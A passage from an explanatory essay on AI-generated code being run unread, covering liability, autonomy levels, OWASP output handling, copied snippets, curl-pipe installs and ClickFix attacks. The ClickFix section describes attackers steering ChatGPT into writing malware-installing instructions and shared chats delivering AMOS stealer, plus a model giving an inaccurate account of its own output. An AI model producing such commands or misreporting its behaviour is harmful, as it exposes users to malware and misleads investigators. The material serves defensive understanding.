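An injured user might avoid this problem by arguing that the assistant itself was defective because it answered an ordinary request with a destructive command. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, given how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. It is surely foreseeable by now that people will run code without reading it. The European Union also says that a manufacturer who designs a product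 that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company could reply that its assistant only supplied information, or that nobody is entitled to expect faultless code. No court has yet applied the new rules to this argument, but it looks stronger than the claim that the script is itself a product.

Even a successful argument wouldn't help the bookkeeper. The directive provides compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of recovering it, but not for data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a late fee she pays because an invoice had the wrong date. Someone who lost a folder of family photographs to a bad delete command would have a better claim, unless a free backup existed. Either of them might still have a claim under other national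 laws.

A user who vibe-codes an app and sells it in the EU can also become a manufacturer, and so could be liable for defects in code she has never read, including security vulnerabilities. She would be exempt if she released it as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. The directive also allows claims against the maker of a defective component, so her customers might be able to pursue the AI company as well, but they would first have to show that the generated code was a component the company had supplied and not just information.

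## How much human judgement remains between an output and its effect?

The amount of human judgement can vary even when one person uses one script, as it did for the bookkeeper, but it varies more between tools. Some tools wait for a person at every step, while others run whatever the model writes.

Suppose a man runs a small online shop on a rented server and asks an AI system to remove old log files from it. A log file is a record that a program keeps of its own activity. His shop software starts a new one each day to list visits to the site, and he has hundreds that he will never open. The same folder contains `payments.log`, which records sales through a payment company he stopped using in March. He needs it for his tax return and has no other copy. The system produces this command:

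`find /srv/shop/logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

The command deletes files in the shop's log folder whose names end in `.log` and whose contents last changed more than 30 days ago. It is correctly written and a reasonable reading of the request, but it also deletes `payments.log`. As with the forgotten `/home` folder, nothing in the command itself shows the problem.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar comparison, changing only the user's role and keeping the request, the model and its tools the same. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They argue that developers can choose it separately from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action.

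### One request, from advice to unattended deletion

The table assumes that the system produces the same command each time, except where it gives only written advice.

| How the shop owner uses the system | Who starts execution | What he sees beforehand | What he can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows written advice | He does, file by file | The advice and the files | Each deletion |
| Reads the command and retypes it | He does | Every character of the command | The command, until he presses Enter |
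| Copies it after reading | He does | The command and anything he checks | The command, until he presses Enter |
| Copies it unread | He does | That there is a command | The command, though he has no reason to |
| Clicks "run" | He does, through the tool | The command, if he looks | The command, until he clicks |
| Approves each command | The agent, once he agrees | Each command in turn | Any command he refuses |
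| Reviews only the result | The agent | Only his own request | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet |
| Sees nothing | An automatic process | Nothing | Nothing, unless he knew to turn it off |

With written advice, he would see the file names and probably notice `payments.log`, as in the disk-space example. If he retypes the command, he doesn't see the file names, but he has to read each part and may wonder what `+30` means. He can also make mistakes, such as leaving out `-name '*.log'`, which would make the command delete old files of every type.

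A user can copy a command and run it without reading it. A careful user who knows `find` could first replace `-delete` with `-print`, which lists the matching files without deleting them, and would see `payments.log` in the list. If he runs the original command unread, he won't see that name even afterwards, because `find` normally prints nothing as it deletes.

A "run" button can take away the small decision of where to run a command, because it can send the command to a terminal that the tool has chosen. To paste the command, the user has to open a terminal and connect to the server, so they at least know which machine they are about to change.

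An agent that asks for approval might propose one command to measure the free disk space, a second to list the folder and a third to delete the files. It chooses each command after reading the output of the one before, so the user can't review the whole plan at the start. But less human mediation can go along with a better command. A chat assistant has to write its command without knowing what is in the folder, whereas an agent that has listed the files may notice `payments.log` and ask about it.

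If a user reviews only the result of an agent's cleanup, he might read that the agent removed 412 files and freed 9 gigabytes. The deletion has already taken effect, so his review comes too late to save a file he needed. Programmers can review results more safely because a coding agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when somebody accepts it.

If the hosting company has a system that responds to a full disk by asking a model for a command and running it, the shop owner sees nothing at the time and finds out when he does his taxes. Somebody at the company decided to set that system up, but probably months earlier and without this folder in mind.

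### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Engineers ranked arrangements like these long before there were language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, they proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the version that later papers usually reprint, the levels are roughly these:

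1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.
7. The computer goes ahead, then always informs the person.
8. The computer informs the person only if asked.
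9. The computer informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) explains that at the lowest levels of the original 1978 scale, a computer still carried out the person's decision. A shop owner who writes his own `find` command is working at those levels. A chat assistant usually operates at level 4, since it offers one command rather than the several high-scoring options that Karnofsky wanted a tool to display. An agent that waits for approval is at level 5, and one that reports afterwards is at level 7.

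For executable answers, the scale misses an important difference between reading a command before copying it and copying it unread. Both are level 4, because the computer suggests an action and the person carries it out. The levels describe who has the power to decide, but a person can have that power without knowing enough to use it. This omission probably matters less for a trained operator of an undersea vehicle than for someone who has never used a terminal.

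*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale more broadly, calling it "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. The paper argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. With the log files, for example, a script could move the old files to a holding folder, email the shop owner a list and delete them a week later unless he objected. This is level 6, so it counts as more automated than asking him to approve a `find` command. Yet he would be much more likely to save `payments.log`, because he would see its name and have a week to respond.

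*Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) treats higher levels as riskier because people have less time to reverse a decision. That is generally true, but the holding folder is an exception, which suggests that designers should consider the time available as well as the level.

### Where a coding tool begins to execute

Jha and colleagues define six levels for AI coding tools, based on what the tool can do and what a person must still approve. The last column applies these levels to the log files.

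| Level | What the tool does | What the person approves | The log-file request |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | Completes the command as he types |
| L1, guided generation | Writes code in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each piece | Supplies the command in a chat |
| L2, multi-file editing | Proposes edits across a project | Each set of changes | Proposes a change to his clean-up script |
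| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and installs packages | Individual commands or risky steps | Asks him, then deletes the files |
| L4, autonomous agent | Completes a task without step-by-step approval | The finished outcome | Deletes the files, then reports |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance work on its own | The agent's policies, and exceptions | Cleans up before he has asked |

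In their account, the security risks change at L3 because the tool starts to execute actions instead of only proposing them. A flaw can then affect the developer's machine or a build server, a computer that assembles and tests software. The risks change again at L4, where flaws can reach shared systems before anyone checks the work. The levels describe how people use a tool, so the same agent can be at L2 for someone who approves every edit and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

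The L3 boundary makes sense for application code, which normally sits in a project until somebody builds and runs it, but it fits shell commands less well. Jha and colleagues describe an L1 tool's reach as the fragment the developer adopts, but a pasted delete command affects every file it matches as soon as the user presses Enter. Someone who pastes commands unread at L1 may also exercise less judgement than someone who reads every approval prompt at L3. At L3, however, the tool can move from one command to the next without a person transferring each one to a terminal.

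### From code completion to coding agents

Since 2021, products have mostly moved towards less human judgement between an output and its effect. That June, GitHub (2021) launched a technical preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions as a developer typed. The developer still had to accept the suggestion and run the program.

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it displayed code in a box with a copy button. People could get an entire program without opening a code editor, but they still had to copy it somewhere else to run it.

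Next, the provider began to run the code. OpenAI's announcement *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a language model by itself can only emit text, and that following any instructions in the text requires "another process". OpenAI's code interpreter was one such process, and it ran Python programs on the company's own computers. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) dates the first version to March and the beta for subscribers to July.

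OpenAI's main safety concern was that the code might have unintended effects in the real world, so it ran the code in a sandbox, blocked internet access and limited the computing resources for each session. Users could upload files and download the results. The shop owner could have uploaded his logs and asked for a chart of visits, and a faulty program would have damaged only the copies. Code interpreter would have run the program without his approval, but away from his server. OpenAI has since relaxed the isolation somewhat. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a ChatGPT tool that downloads files from public web addresses into the sandbox.

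In June 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* introduced Artifacts, a window beside the chat for content such as code snippets and website designs. A small web app such as the mortgage calculator can appear there, so its code is already running in the browser when the user starts judging it.

Coding agents then brought execution to the user's own machine. Jha and colleagues credit the Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, with giving agents a common way to use outside tools. In 2025 and 2026, agents such as Claude Code and Codex could run commands and install packages. Agents commonly asked the user before doing anything risky, but developers offered settings that approved some or all actions automatically. Some agents now open pull requests in the background, and some AI app builders publish the finished application themselves. Jha and colleagues describe GitHub Copilot, which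 began by completing lines of code, as one of the tools that can execute code with limited human guidance.

The older arrangements are still available. The shop owner can ask a chat assistant for the command and paste it into a terminal, even if the company that makes the assistant also sells an agent.

### Output that goes straight to an interpreter

In these products, the user knows that an AI system is writing code or doing a task, but a company can also build a model into its own software so that other programs run the model's output without anyone looking at it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, treats this as a security flaw if the software doesn't check the output properly. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the example of an application that passes a model's output directly to a system shell, the program that carries out typed commands, or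 to a function such as `eval`, which runs text as code. Anyone who can influence the model's input may then be able to run code on the company's server.

Another of its examples is a chat feature for querying a database. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the application runs it without checking it. The flaw can also affect the person reading a reply. If the reply contains JavaScript and the website doesn't neutralise it, the browser may run the code while the reader thinks she is looking at text.

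OWASP distinguishes improper handling of a model's output from overreliance, which is trusting that output too much. The shop owner who pastes a command without reading it is an example of overreliance. The hosting company that sends unchecked output to a shell is handling it improperly, and this is a flaw in its software even if every command so far has been correct.

OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and checking what it sends. Most of the checks it recommends are automatic, so a person doesn't have to read every output. For databases, it recommends parameterised queries, in which a programmer writes the query in advance and leaves blanks for values. The database treats anything put in a blank as a value, not as a new instruction.

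The hosting company could apply the same idea to the log files. An engineer could write a command that deletes only daily visit logs, and let the model choose how many days of logs to keep. A bad choice might delete too many visit logs, but no number could delete `payments.log`. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's list of permitted answers, this limits the system to jobs that somebody anticipated.

### Can the same text be an answer and an action?

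The shop owner can question, change or ignore the `find` command when it appears in a chat window, but when the hosting company's automatic system runs exactly the same command, it deletes his files before he knows the command exists. Whoever connects the model to the shell therefore determines whether the text is an answer or an action.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, distinguished a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice, from a computer that controls a process such as a power plant. He compared the decision aid to an organisation's research staff and the controlling computer to its command staff. In his diagrams, advice goes to a human operator, who then issues commands. An operator has to turn written advice into commands, but an executable answer is already a command, so a developer can remove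 the operator without changing the text.

A developer could exploit this distinction by putting a button in front of every command and calling the results answers, but a click adds little judgement when the person, like the bookkeeper, can't read the code. If the shop owner pastes the command without reading it, that is close to letting an agent act. Showing him a list of files that includes `payments.log` would give him a reason to refuse.

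Requiring a click still prevents the deletion from happening while he is away, even if he wouldn't understand what he was approving. Suppose he makes his request and then leaves for the weekend. `payments.log` will still be there on Monday if he asked for advice or for a command to paste, or if the agent needs his approval to delete it. An agent that asks only about risky steps may have deleted it, depending on whether the tool treats removing old logs as risky. An agent that reports only at the end will already have deleted it.

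## What did copied snippets and piped install scripts show before AI?

The shop owner could have found his `find` command without an AI system, in a stranger's post on a programming website. Programmers have copied code from such posts for years. Many also install software by pasting a command that downloads and immediately runs a script. Researchers have measured how copied code affects finished software, and criminals now exploit people's willingness to paste commands.

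### The same tasks with different sources

Stack Overflow, launched in 2008, is a question-and-answer site for programmers. Answers often include a snippet, a few lines of code ready to copy. Other users comment on answers and vote them up or down, and upvotes earn the writer reputation points. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

In an experiment first presented in 2016, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android programmers, most of them students, four tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. One task was to store a user's password on the phone. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked, and the instructions didn't mention security. Each participant could use only the sources assigned to their group.

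| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Official Android documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 10 |

Participants restricted to Stack Overflow solved 67% of their tasks, compared with 40% for those restricted to the official documentation. But the two groups, which were about the same size, produced equal numbers of secure solutions, so the additional working solutions in the Stack Overflow group were all insecure. One explanation is that snippets helped people finish tasks they would otherwise have abandoned, but not securely. An insecure app can be worse than an unfinished one, because nobody is harmed by an app that was never finished.

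Some participants recognised the problem, including one who called a snippet "a very bad idea" and used it anyway. The 14 professionals solved slightly more tasks than the students, but their solutions were no more secure. Participants with a free choice of sources mostly read the official documentation, then often pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

### Tracing snippets into finished software

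When a banking app connects to the bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, which is cryptographic evidence of which website the server belongs to. If the app accepts any certificate, someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can impersonate the bank and read the traffic. The app still works normally, so the customer doesn't notice.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues looked for mistakes like this in 1.3 million free Android apps. They collected 3,834 distinct security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples marked 1,161 of them as insecure. They then searched the apps for code with the same structure as the snippets. About 15% of the apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

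That figure depends heavily on a single snippet, which makes an app accept any certificate and appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 affected apps. Most of the matches were to code in questions, which people often post because it doesn't work, and only 3% of all the apps contained a snippet from an answer. Some developers may have taken the code from somewhere else and then asked about it on Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues concede that they can't fully prove where the code came from, but they think Stack Overflow is very likely, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. The study is stronger evidence that identical insecure code was widespread than that Stack Overflow was its source.

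Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) had better evidence of where the code came from in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*. They examined C++ answers whose web addresses appeared in GitHub files, usually a sign that a developer had credited the source. Reviewers spent 868 hours on 2,056 distinct snippets and judged 99 of them (about 5%) vulnerable.

GitHub files contained 2,859 links to the answers with the vulnerable snippets, a figure the paper's abstract misreports as the number of projects that reused the snippets. An automated search found 287 files that might contain the flaws, of which 34 had been corrected and 253 had not. These counts are rough, since the search was right about 79% of the time and the reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases.

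Verdi and colleagues sent 174 notices to the projects and received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaws, but only two developers said they had fixed them. Eight kept the code, arguing that nobody could exploit it because their software wouldn't be exposed online.

### What votes and comments caught

Voters are good at catching code that doesn't work, because those who try it notice. But an answer that turns off certificate checks makes an error message disappear, so it looks like a success to most voters.

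Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, checked 1,429 answers containing Java security code and found 45% of them insecure. The rate is much higher than the 5% for C++ because they looked only at security code, where mistakes are easier to make and matter more. They also chose code that appeared in more than one post.

Accepted answers were no safer, with 45% of them insecure too. Of the answers by "trusted users", who had at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones. A high score was therefore no sign of security, though the difference was not statistically significant and doesn't show that voters preferred insecure code.

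Commenters sometimes caught insecure advice. In one case from 2011, the accepted answer recommended an outdated encryption method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013. More often, nobody objected. Chen and colleagues examined 32 nearly identical answers with unsafe connection code. One contained its own warning, six had a comment about the problem, and the other 25 had neither.

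Even a warning may not stop people from copying. Verdi and colleagues describe an answer for generating random text that had more than 174,000 views, although commenters had pointed out a vulnerability. In the version they printed, the code picks each character from 62 letters and digits plus an invisible marker that ends the text. If someone used it to make ten-character passwords, about 15% would be too short.

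Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than insecure snippets without them. This is probably because popular posts attract both more commenters and more people who copy the code, not because the warnings encouraged copying.

### Piping an installer into a shell

dstreefkerk (2026), in *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision*, observes that many developer and AI tools now begin with the same instruction, to paste a line like this into a terminal:

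`curl -fsSL https://example.com/install.sh | sh`

It works as follows:

1. `curl`, a download program, requests the file `install.sh` from the server at example.com. The `L` makes it follow any redirection to another address.
2. The server sends back a script, which typically works out what operating system the user has, downloads the right version of the software and changes some settings.
3. The vertical bar, called a pipe, sends the script to the shell `sh` instead of displaying it.
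4. The shell runs the commands as they arrive, with the user's privileges.

A user who pipes an install script into a shell normally sees only the messages that the script prints. The command doesn't save a copy of the script, so there may be nothing to inspect afterwards. If the connection drops, the shell may run an incomplete script, and a command to delete `~/tool/old` could arrive as a command to delete `~/tool`. Careful authors avoid this by putting everything in a function that is called only on the last line.

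A cautious user might open the address in a browser first, but the server can send a clean script to browsers and a different one to `curl`. As tferdinand explains in *Why `curl | bash` is a dangerous bad habit*, this is possible because a request usually includes the name of the program that made it. Sending different programs different responses is ordinary web behaviour, and some automation tools rely on it.

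Users could check an install script by displaying it with `curl` before piping it to a shell. But a server can sometimes detect whether the script is being displayed or run, as a 2016 demonstration showed. The script starts with a command that waits for two seconds, followed by a lot of filler. If `curl` is only saving or displaying the text, the download continues steadily. If a shell is running it, the shell stops reading during the wait, the computer's buffers fill up and the download stalls. The server can detect the stall and send a malicious ending only to people who are running the script. Saving the script, reading it and running that same copy avoids the problem. An attacker would seldom need this trick, though, if most people don't look at the script.

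The `https` in the address lets `curl` check that it is connected to example.com and that nobody altered the script on the way. It doesn't show that example.com belongs to the company the user has in mind, that nobody has broken into the server, or that the script is well written.

A digital signature can protect against a break-in. The publisher signs the file with a secret key kept somewhere else, and the user's computer checks the signature with a matching public key. This shows that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file. But a publisher can sign a harmful script, by mistake or on purpose. Someone who alters the web page displaying the install command can also substitute a command that skips the check. dstreefkerk stresses this last risk, which most criticism of piped installs overlooks.

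People who defend piped installs argue that installing any unread program requires similar trust. Someone who downloads a normal installer from example.com doesn't read it either, and it may run with administrator privileges. If the company wanted to steal the user's files, it could use the installed program to do so. This argument is mostly right when the alternative is an installer from the same website. It is weaker when the alternative is a package from a Linux distribution such as Debian, whose maintainers prepare the software and sign what they publish. All users can get the same package, so one who finds a problem can warn the others.

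### ClickFix and shared AI chats

In a ClickFix attack, a web page persuades visitors to paste and run a command on their own computer, for example by claiming that it repairs a fault or proves they are human. The command usually downloads and runs a malicious program, much as an ordinary install line downloads and runs a useful one. According to Security Point Break's *ClickFix Targets macOS via Malicious AI-tool Ads* (2026), the method has spread since March 2024 from petty criminals to state-backed spies.

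Estimates of how common ClickFix is vary widely. SC Media, citing Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025, puts ClickFix at 47% of initial break-ins and phishing at 35%. But Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) ranks phishing first in the first quarter of 2026, citing the security company Cisco Talos, which found phishing in over a third of the cases where it could tell how attackers got in. The 47% is hard to generalise from because the companies investigate different incidents, and the categories may overlap, since a phishing email can lead to a ClickFix page. Still, DeGrazia, in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, also describes growing use of ClickFix by criminals linked to ransomware over the year to April 2026.

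Some attackers have put malicious commands in AI chats. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users publish conversations on the company's own site. Gridinsoft's *AI Chats Are Delivering AMOS Stealer Through Google Search Results* describes a case that the security company Huntress investigated in December 2025. The victim searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac, and two of the top results were shared conversations, one from ChatGPT and one from Grok. They included numbered steps and a reassurance that the process wouldn't touch personal data. The command installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords and other data.

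Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* explains how attackers made a similar page, a fake guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser. They prompted ChatGPT until it produced the instructions they wanted, then cleaned up the conversation before sharing it. IT-Online reports that they bought Google ads to reach people searching for the browser. The page really was on chatgpt.com, so visitors couldn't tell from the address that attackers had steered the conversation.

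Attackers have also used Claude's shared chats to give people commands that install malware. VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Claude.ai shared chats to spread ClickFix instructions and MacSync malware* reports that the security company Trend Micro tracked six waves of these attacks over seven weeks. The attacks relied on victims running the commands themselves and didn't exploit a flaw in Claude.

The method also works without AI. The Eclectic Light Company's *More malware from Google search* (January 2026) described an almost identical attack that used articles on the publishing site Medium. The attackers had encoded part of the command as a string of letters and digits, so even someone who knew shell commands couldn't read it at a glance.

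### Public posts and generated answers

The posted answers that Verdi and colleagues studied averaged more than 95,000 views, so one reader who spotted a flaw could warn thousands of others. Often only one person sees a generated answer, and that person may not read it. Private answers therefore lack this safeguard, but Chen and colleagues' 25 answers without warnings suggest that it was weak for security.

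Users can also correct a public post, though this doesn't repair copies that people have already made. Nobody can edit a generated script on a user's computer either. But an AI company might be able to train its next model to stop recommending a broken encryption method, which would change many future answers at once, whereas on Stack Overflow someone would have to find and correct each old post.

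Generated code usually fits the user's situation better than a copied snippet does. If the bookkeeper had found a script on Stack Overflow, she would have had to change the folder name and perhaps the date format. In doing so, she might have noticed that her suppliers wrote dates differently. An assistant can fill in the right folder name for her, so she can run the script without reading it. But she can also ask the assistant what a line does. One of Acar and colleagues' participants complained while scrolling through snippets, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it."

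A post has an identifiable author, or at least a username with a history. That history is a poor guide to security, but readers can ask the author a question or check their other answers for the same mistake. Generated code has no comparable author, and asking the model is not an adequate substitute because its explanation of why it produced something may be inaccurate. Kroll's *New AMOS infection vector highlights risks around AI adoption* describes investigators asking ChatGPT why it had given a malicious response in a shared chat. It replied that it would never usually do so.

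Identical copies are also easier to trace. Fischer and colleagues could search 1.3 million apps for copied snippets because the snippets had spread with few changes. A model may repeat a mistake in many programs that differ in names and structure, so a search for copies of one program would miss most of the others.

A criminal can post a malicious command on a public page and wait for people to find it, but normally can't choose what an assistant tells someone else in a private chat. There are exceptions, such as when a model invents a package name that an attacker has registered. Still, someone who asks an assistant how to free disk space is usually safer from ClickFix than someone who opens a stranger's shared chat about it.

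## How often is AI-written code run without being read?

Nobody records whether the shop owner reads his `find` command before pasting it. Software companies keep better records of what their developers do, and several firms have surveyed developers about how they check AI-written code. The published figures measure three different things, but reporters often treat them as one.

Suppose a developer at the shop owner's hosting company asks an agent for a script that moves old customer files to cheaper storage. She might read the script before she runs it on her own computer, or run it first and read it before committing it (saving the change in the project's permanent history). Or she might leave the reading to a colleague, who looks at the script before it reaches production, the version of the system that serves customers. Reading at either of the later stages protects her colleagues and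 the customers, but by then a bad delete command would already have removed files from her computer. If she runs the script first and reads it before the commit, she will still count as careful in a survey about commits.

The shop owner and the bookkeeper don't commit anything or send it to production. For them, only reading before the first run matters.

### What developers and managers report

Three of the companies behind the most quoted figures sell products that help with unread code. Sonar, which published the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), sells a tool that checks code automatically. New Relic, which published *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), sells software for monitoring programs in production. Cloudsmith sells a system for storing and tracking packages and finished programs. Its figures come from the *Artifact Management Report 2025* (2025) and a 2026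 report, whose main results appear in Sync NI's *31% of Organizations Dedicate Less than 10 Hours per Month to Oversight*.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, October 2025 | 1,149 professional developers worldwide who had used AI at work | Do you always check AI code before committing it? | 48% agreed completely |
| New Relic, 2026 | 200 US managers and executives with a say in buying software | Do your teams trust AI code enough to ship it to production without checking it line by line? | 62% said often, or often or always |
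| Cloudsmith, 2025 | 307 people who used AI in their development work | Do you review AI code before every deployment? | 67% said yes |
| Cloudsmith, 2026 | People whose organisations mostly (93%) used AI-written code | How long does your organisation spend validating, auditing or securing it? | 31% said 10 hours a month or less |

None of these questions is about reading code before running it. Sonar's comes closest, and is also the one the press has most often misreported. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* said in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. But another 27% of Sonar's respondents apparently agreed "somewhat" that they always check, presumably meaning they usually do, and only 14% disagreed.

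Sonar's other well-known figure is that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. That counts every answer except "completely agree". Sonar also counted only complete agreement in its figure for checking, so it reported the highest possible level of distrust and the lowest possible level of checking.

The word "check" can also cover more than reading. A developer who ran some tests, or put the code through Sonar's own tool, could truthfully say that she always checks it without reading it. So the share who always read the code may well be below 48%. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* shows that the company also invited members of its own user community to take part. People who already use a checking tool probably check more than most developers.

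New Relic's 62% is weaker evidence. The respondents were managers estimating what their teams do. A team that skims each change, reads the risky parts closely and runs a full set of tests would still count as shipping code without checking it line by line. The report also describes the answer inconsistently, as "often" in the text, "often or always" on the chart, and trusting AI code "before review" in the key findings. New Relic argues that reading source code is no longer the main way to understand a system and that companies should rely more on evidence from running software. That may be right, but New Relic sells monitoring products that collect this evidence, so it was likely to reach that conclusion anyway.

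The Cloudsmith figures are also hard to interpret. Ten hours a month could be plenty for a firm with two programmers but negligible for a bank. The 31% includes 5% who gave a clearer answer, that they don't explicitly audit AI code at all. In the 2025 survey, whose sample size comes from SC Media, the third who didn't review code before every deployment may have reviewed it before most.

Stack Overflow, which has an interest in developers wanting answers from people, published its 2026 survey on 6 October. Libnanews' *Developers* reports 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, collected between June and August from people recruited through channels such as Stack Overflow's website, blog and mailing list. Almost half said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions. In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*,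 the company's chief executive calls developers' scepticism "a critical safeguard". But a sceptical developer with a deadline may still run the code unread, and these trust figures don't measure how often developers verify AI's work.

The survey results seem to conflict on whether vibe coding is normal. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 72% of developers said they didn't do it, 5% rejected it outright and only 12% said yes, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. A year later, 95% of New Relic's managers said that their organisations permitted it for production software. That figure measures permission rather than use, and tools changed a lot between the two surveys. The managers may also have used the term broadly, to include reviewed code.

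### A company that doubled its output

Pull request records do not rely on people to describe their own habits. The website that hosts a project stores every comment and approval, so the records show whether somebody reviewed a proposed change before it was merged, or accepted into the project. Merging normally happens after the author has run the code but before the code goes into production.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

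The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all. He et al. can't tell which, but they found that the typical reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Reviewers would probably have commented more often if they had read the extra changes as closely as before.

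However, reviewers weren't more lenient towards AI code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that those labelled AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review after June 2025. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers seem to have had too many changes to handle, whether or not AI wrote them.

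The company merged nearly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. Developers also weren't more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues call these results evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't go as far as claiming that the missing reviews had been adding little, though the results could suggest it. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality if approval has become easier, and developers won't reverse a change over a security flaw they haven't noticed. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so its doubling of output is probably near the upper end of what other companies could expect.

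### Pull requests on GitHub

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter studied. A person other than the author reviewed around 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may be due more to which contributors used AI than to how reviewers treated the code.

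Bodkin and colleagues found much less human review of pull requests from accounts that merge at least 300 in a quarter, which usually means that somebody is running automated tools. In the full set of projects, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. People still reviewed pull requests from other accounts but commented less. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without. Some of the code without such signs was probably AI-written too, since the researchers could detect only AI use that had left a trace.

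Across GitHub more widely, review of AI-written changes seems to be the exception. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects and found that most of the AI-generated ones received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, and the people involved were often giving instructions to an agent instead of judging the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise reports that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project's code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members did. For changes written by people alone, the study found the opposite, as one would expect.

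These results differ sharply from the rates of 70% to 80% in Bodkin and colleagues' projects. The most likely reason is that well-known AI organisations have teams of reviewers, while many GitHub projects have a single owner with nobody else to review the code. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the owner may have read every line and merged it without leaving a comment, and the person who prompted the AI may have read it earlier.

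Other researchers have found that AI-written changes get more discussion than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. But a study of review conversations leaves out pull requests that had none, and comment counts can include bots, which wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied. Both findings are compatible with people arguing over some AI-written changes at length and never looking at many others.

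### Approving a command before it runs

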